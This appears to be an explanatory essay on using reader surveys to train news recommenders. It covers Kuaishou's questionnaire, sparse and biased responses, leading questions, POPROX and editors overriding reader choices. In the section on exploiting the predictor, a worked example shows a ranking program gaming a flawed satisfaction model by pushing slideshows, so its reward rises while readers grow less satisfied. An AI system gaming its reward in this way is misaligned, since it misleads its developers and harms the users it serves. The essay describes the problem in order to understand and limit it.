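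The practice is common on large platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven of them, five of which already used surveys about individual items. Some evidence suggests that this improves quality. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also said that predicted answers were associated with long-term user retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

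### Too few answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou shows a one-tap question on about 0.5% of views, asking whether the viewer is satisfied with the video. Fewer than 2% of people respond, so the company gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

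At that rate, a news site where readers open a million stories a day would collect fewer than 100 answers a day. It would need about 180 answers per story to distinguish, at two standard errors, a story that satisfies 70% of its readers from one that satisfies 60%. The site would therefore have to rely on a model that combines answers about many stories.

Kuaishou's developers also had to stop data on clicks and viewing time from swamping the answers. They gave the answers a small, separate set of parameters that clicks can't alter, and trained the main ranking to favour videos that people said satisfied them over videos that didn't. In a week-long A/B test on two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time by 0.6% and 0.5%. Li and colleagues call the main gains statistically significant but don't give margins of error. The test measured satisfaction with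 the same questionnaire used in training, so it doesn't show whether viewers were happier by any other measure.

The few readers who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 700 of 1,000 readers are satisfied with a story and 300 aren't, but 1% of the satisfied readers answer and 3% of the others do. The site gets seven favorable answers and nine unfavorable ones, and concludes that most readers disliked the story. Inverse propensity scoring could correct this, but the site would have to guess how likely each kind of reader was to answer, whereas MSN's program had set its own probabilities.

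### Flattering answers and leading questions

People may describe the reader they would like to be. Someone who says she wants more foreign news may mean it, or may think a well-informed person would say so. Survey researchers sometimes avoid this problem by asking indirectly. Participants in the workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post would make others angry than when asked whether it makes them angry.

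Generous answers are also a problem. On five-point scales, platforms struggled to get anything except fours and fives, and "worth your time" was too low a standard to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube addressed this with a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

Whoever writes the question therefore has much control over the reward. "Did you enjoy this?" would favour the celebrity separation over the budget vote, and "Is this important for people to know?" would probably do the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A newsroom could do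 the same and present its own preferences as its readers' wishes.

### When the program exploits the predictor

One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Such predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers, but they can still be useful on average. If the relationship is linear and the program shows items whose predictions are two standard deviations above average, the actual answers for those items will average 0.4 standard deviations above the overall mean.

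That calculation assumes the errors stay the same once the program starts to optimise, and they may not. Suppose readers spend a long time on picture slideshows because the pages load slowly. The prediction model has learned that long visits usually mean satisfied readers, so it predicts that 80% will be satisfied with a slideshow, when the true figure is 40%. For all other stories, it correctly predicts 60%.

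| Share of slideshows shown | Predicted satisfaction | Real satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 50.0% |

The model looks accurate when slideshows are rare. A program that uses its predictions as a reward will show more slideshows, and its measured reward will rise while readers become less satisfied. This is reward hacking, even though the reward came from asking people what they thought. Cunningham and colleagues report that a model's accuracy can differ between subjects, such as cats and politics, so a program could exploit its errors on the subjects it predicts less well.

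Developers can limit the damage by continuing to survey readers about whatever the program now shows and retraining the model on their answers. With 100 answers a day, though, developers could take weeks to notice a problem with one kind of story, and by then the program may have found another.

### POPROX, a newsletter for research

Academics who want to study these questions usually have no news readers to ask. POPROX, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives them access to some. Since January 2025 it has sent a daily email of Associated Press stories, chosen for each subscriber, to people who have agreed to take part in research. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe what they learned from building it.

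Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics, from "not at all interested" to "very interested", and can change the ratings at any time. The developers found no news recommendation research that used such ratings, and adapted a model trained on clicks from another news service. The system produces two rankings and merges them. One uses the subscriber's past clicks, and the other treats descriptions of the topics as if they were headlines the subscriber had liked or disliked.

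How much weight each ranking should have is still unsettled. If someone says she wants science and clicks on football, the system should respect her stated wish to some extent, but standard accuracy tests mostly measure whether it predicts the football clicks. The developers rely largely on "taste-testing", their term for looking at the recommendations and judging whether they seem right, but they aren't entirely satisfied with it.

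POPROX also sends a short weekly survey asking subscribers about their experience of the newsletter. Surveys matter more for an email than for a website, since many people read only the headlines and never click. A subscriber who learns all she needs from ten headlines looks the same in the click log as one who deletes the email. But getting answers has proved hard. Very few subscribers have filled in the surveys, even though they signed up for research, and the team is considering incentives. Higley and colleagues report no findings from the answers, and POPROX has not yet shown what happens when a recommender acts on them.

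### News nobody asked for

Many editors would object to this kind of reward even if every reader answered honestly. Readers can't ask for a story they don't know exists. A subscriber can tell POPROX that she likes health news, but she can't ask about neglect at a particular care home before a reporter has uncovered it. She may also prefer not to hear about things that other people need her to know, as a voter or a neighbour. In Milli and colleagues' re-ranking, giving people the political posts they wanted meant showing them less from the other side. Higley and colleagues acknowledge that giving readers more control may leave them less informed.

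Editors who override a reader's wishes also need a justification. It is her time, and she knows more than they do about her life and what she has already read. Editors have their own tastes and blind spots, and can mistake a story that interests journalists for one that matters to the public. Sending people worthy stories also doesn't help if those stories make them unsubscribe.

The justification is strong for a storm warning, because the reader would almost certainly want it if she knew about the storm. It is reasonable for a report on the care home, because the residents have a stake in whether the public finds out. It is weak for an opera review, and an editor who shows one to a reader who has asked not to see arts coverage is probably just imposing their own taste.

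Readers may also want a newspaper to override their choices at times. Some people subscribe because they trust editors to choose stories for them. A site could ask subscribers how much of the page editors should fill with stories the subscribers wouldn't have picked themselves.

A news outlet could also ask readers after they see a story whether they are glad they did. Suppose editors send 1,000 readers an explanation of new pension rules that only 30 of them would have requested. If 400 later say they are glad they saw it, the editors' choice has much more support than 30 requests would have given it. If only 50 do, the editors would need to justify sending it by something other than those readers' own benefit.
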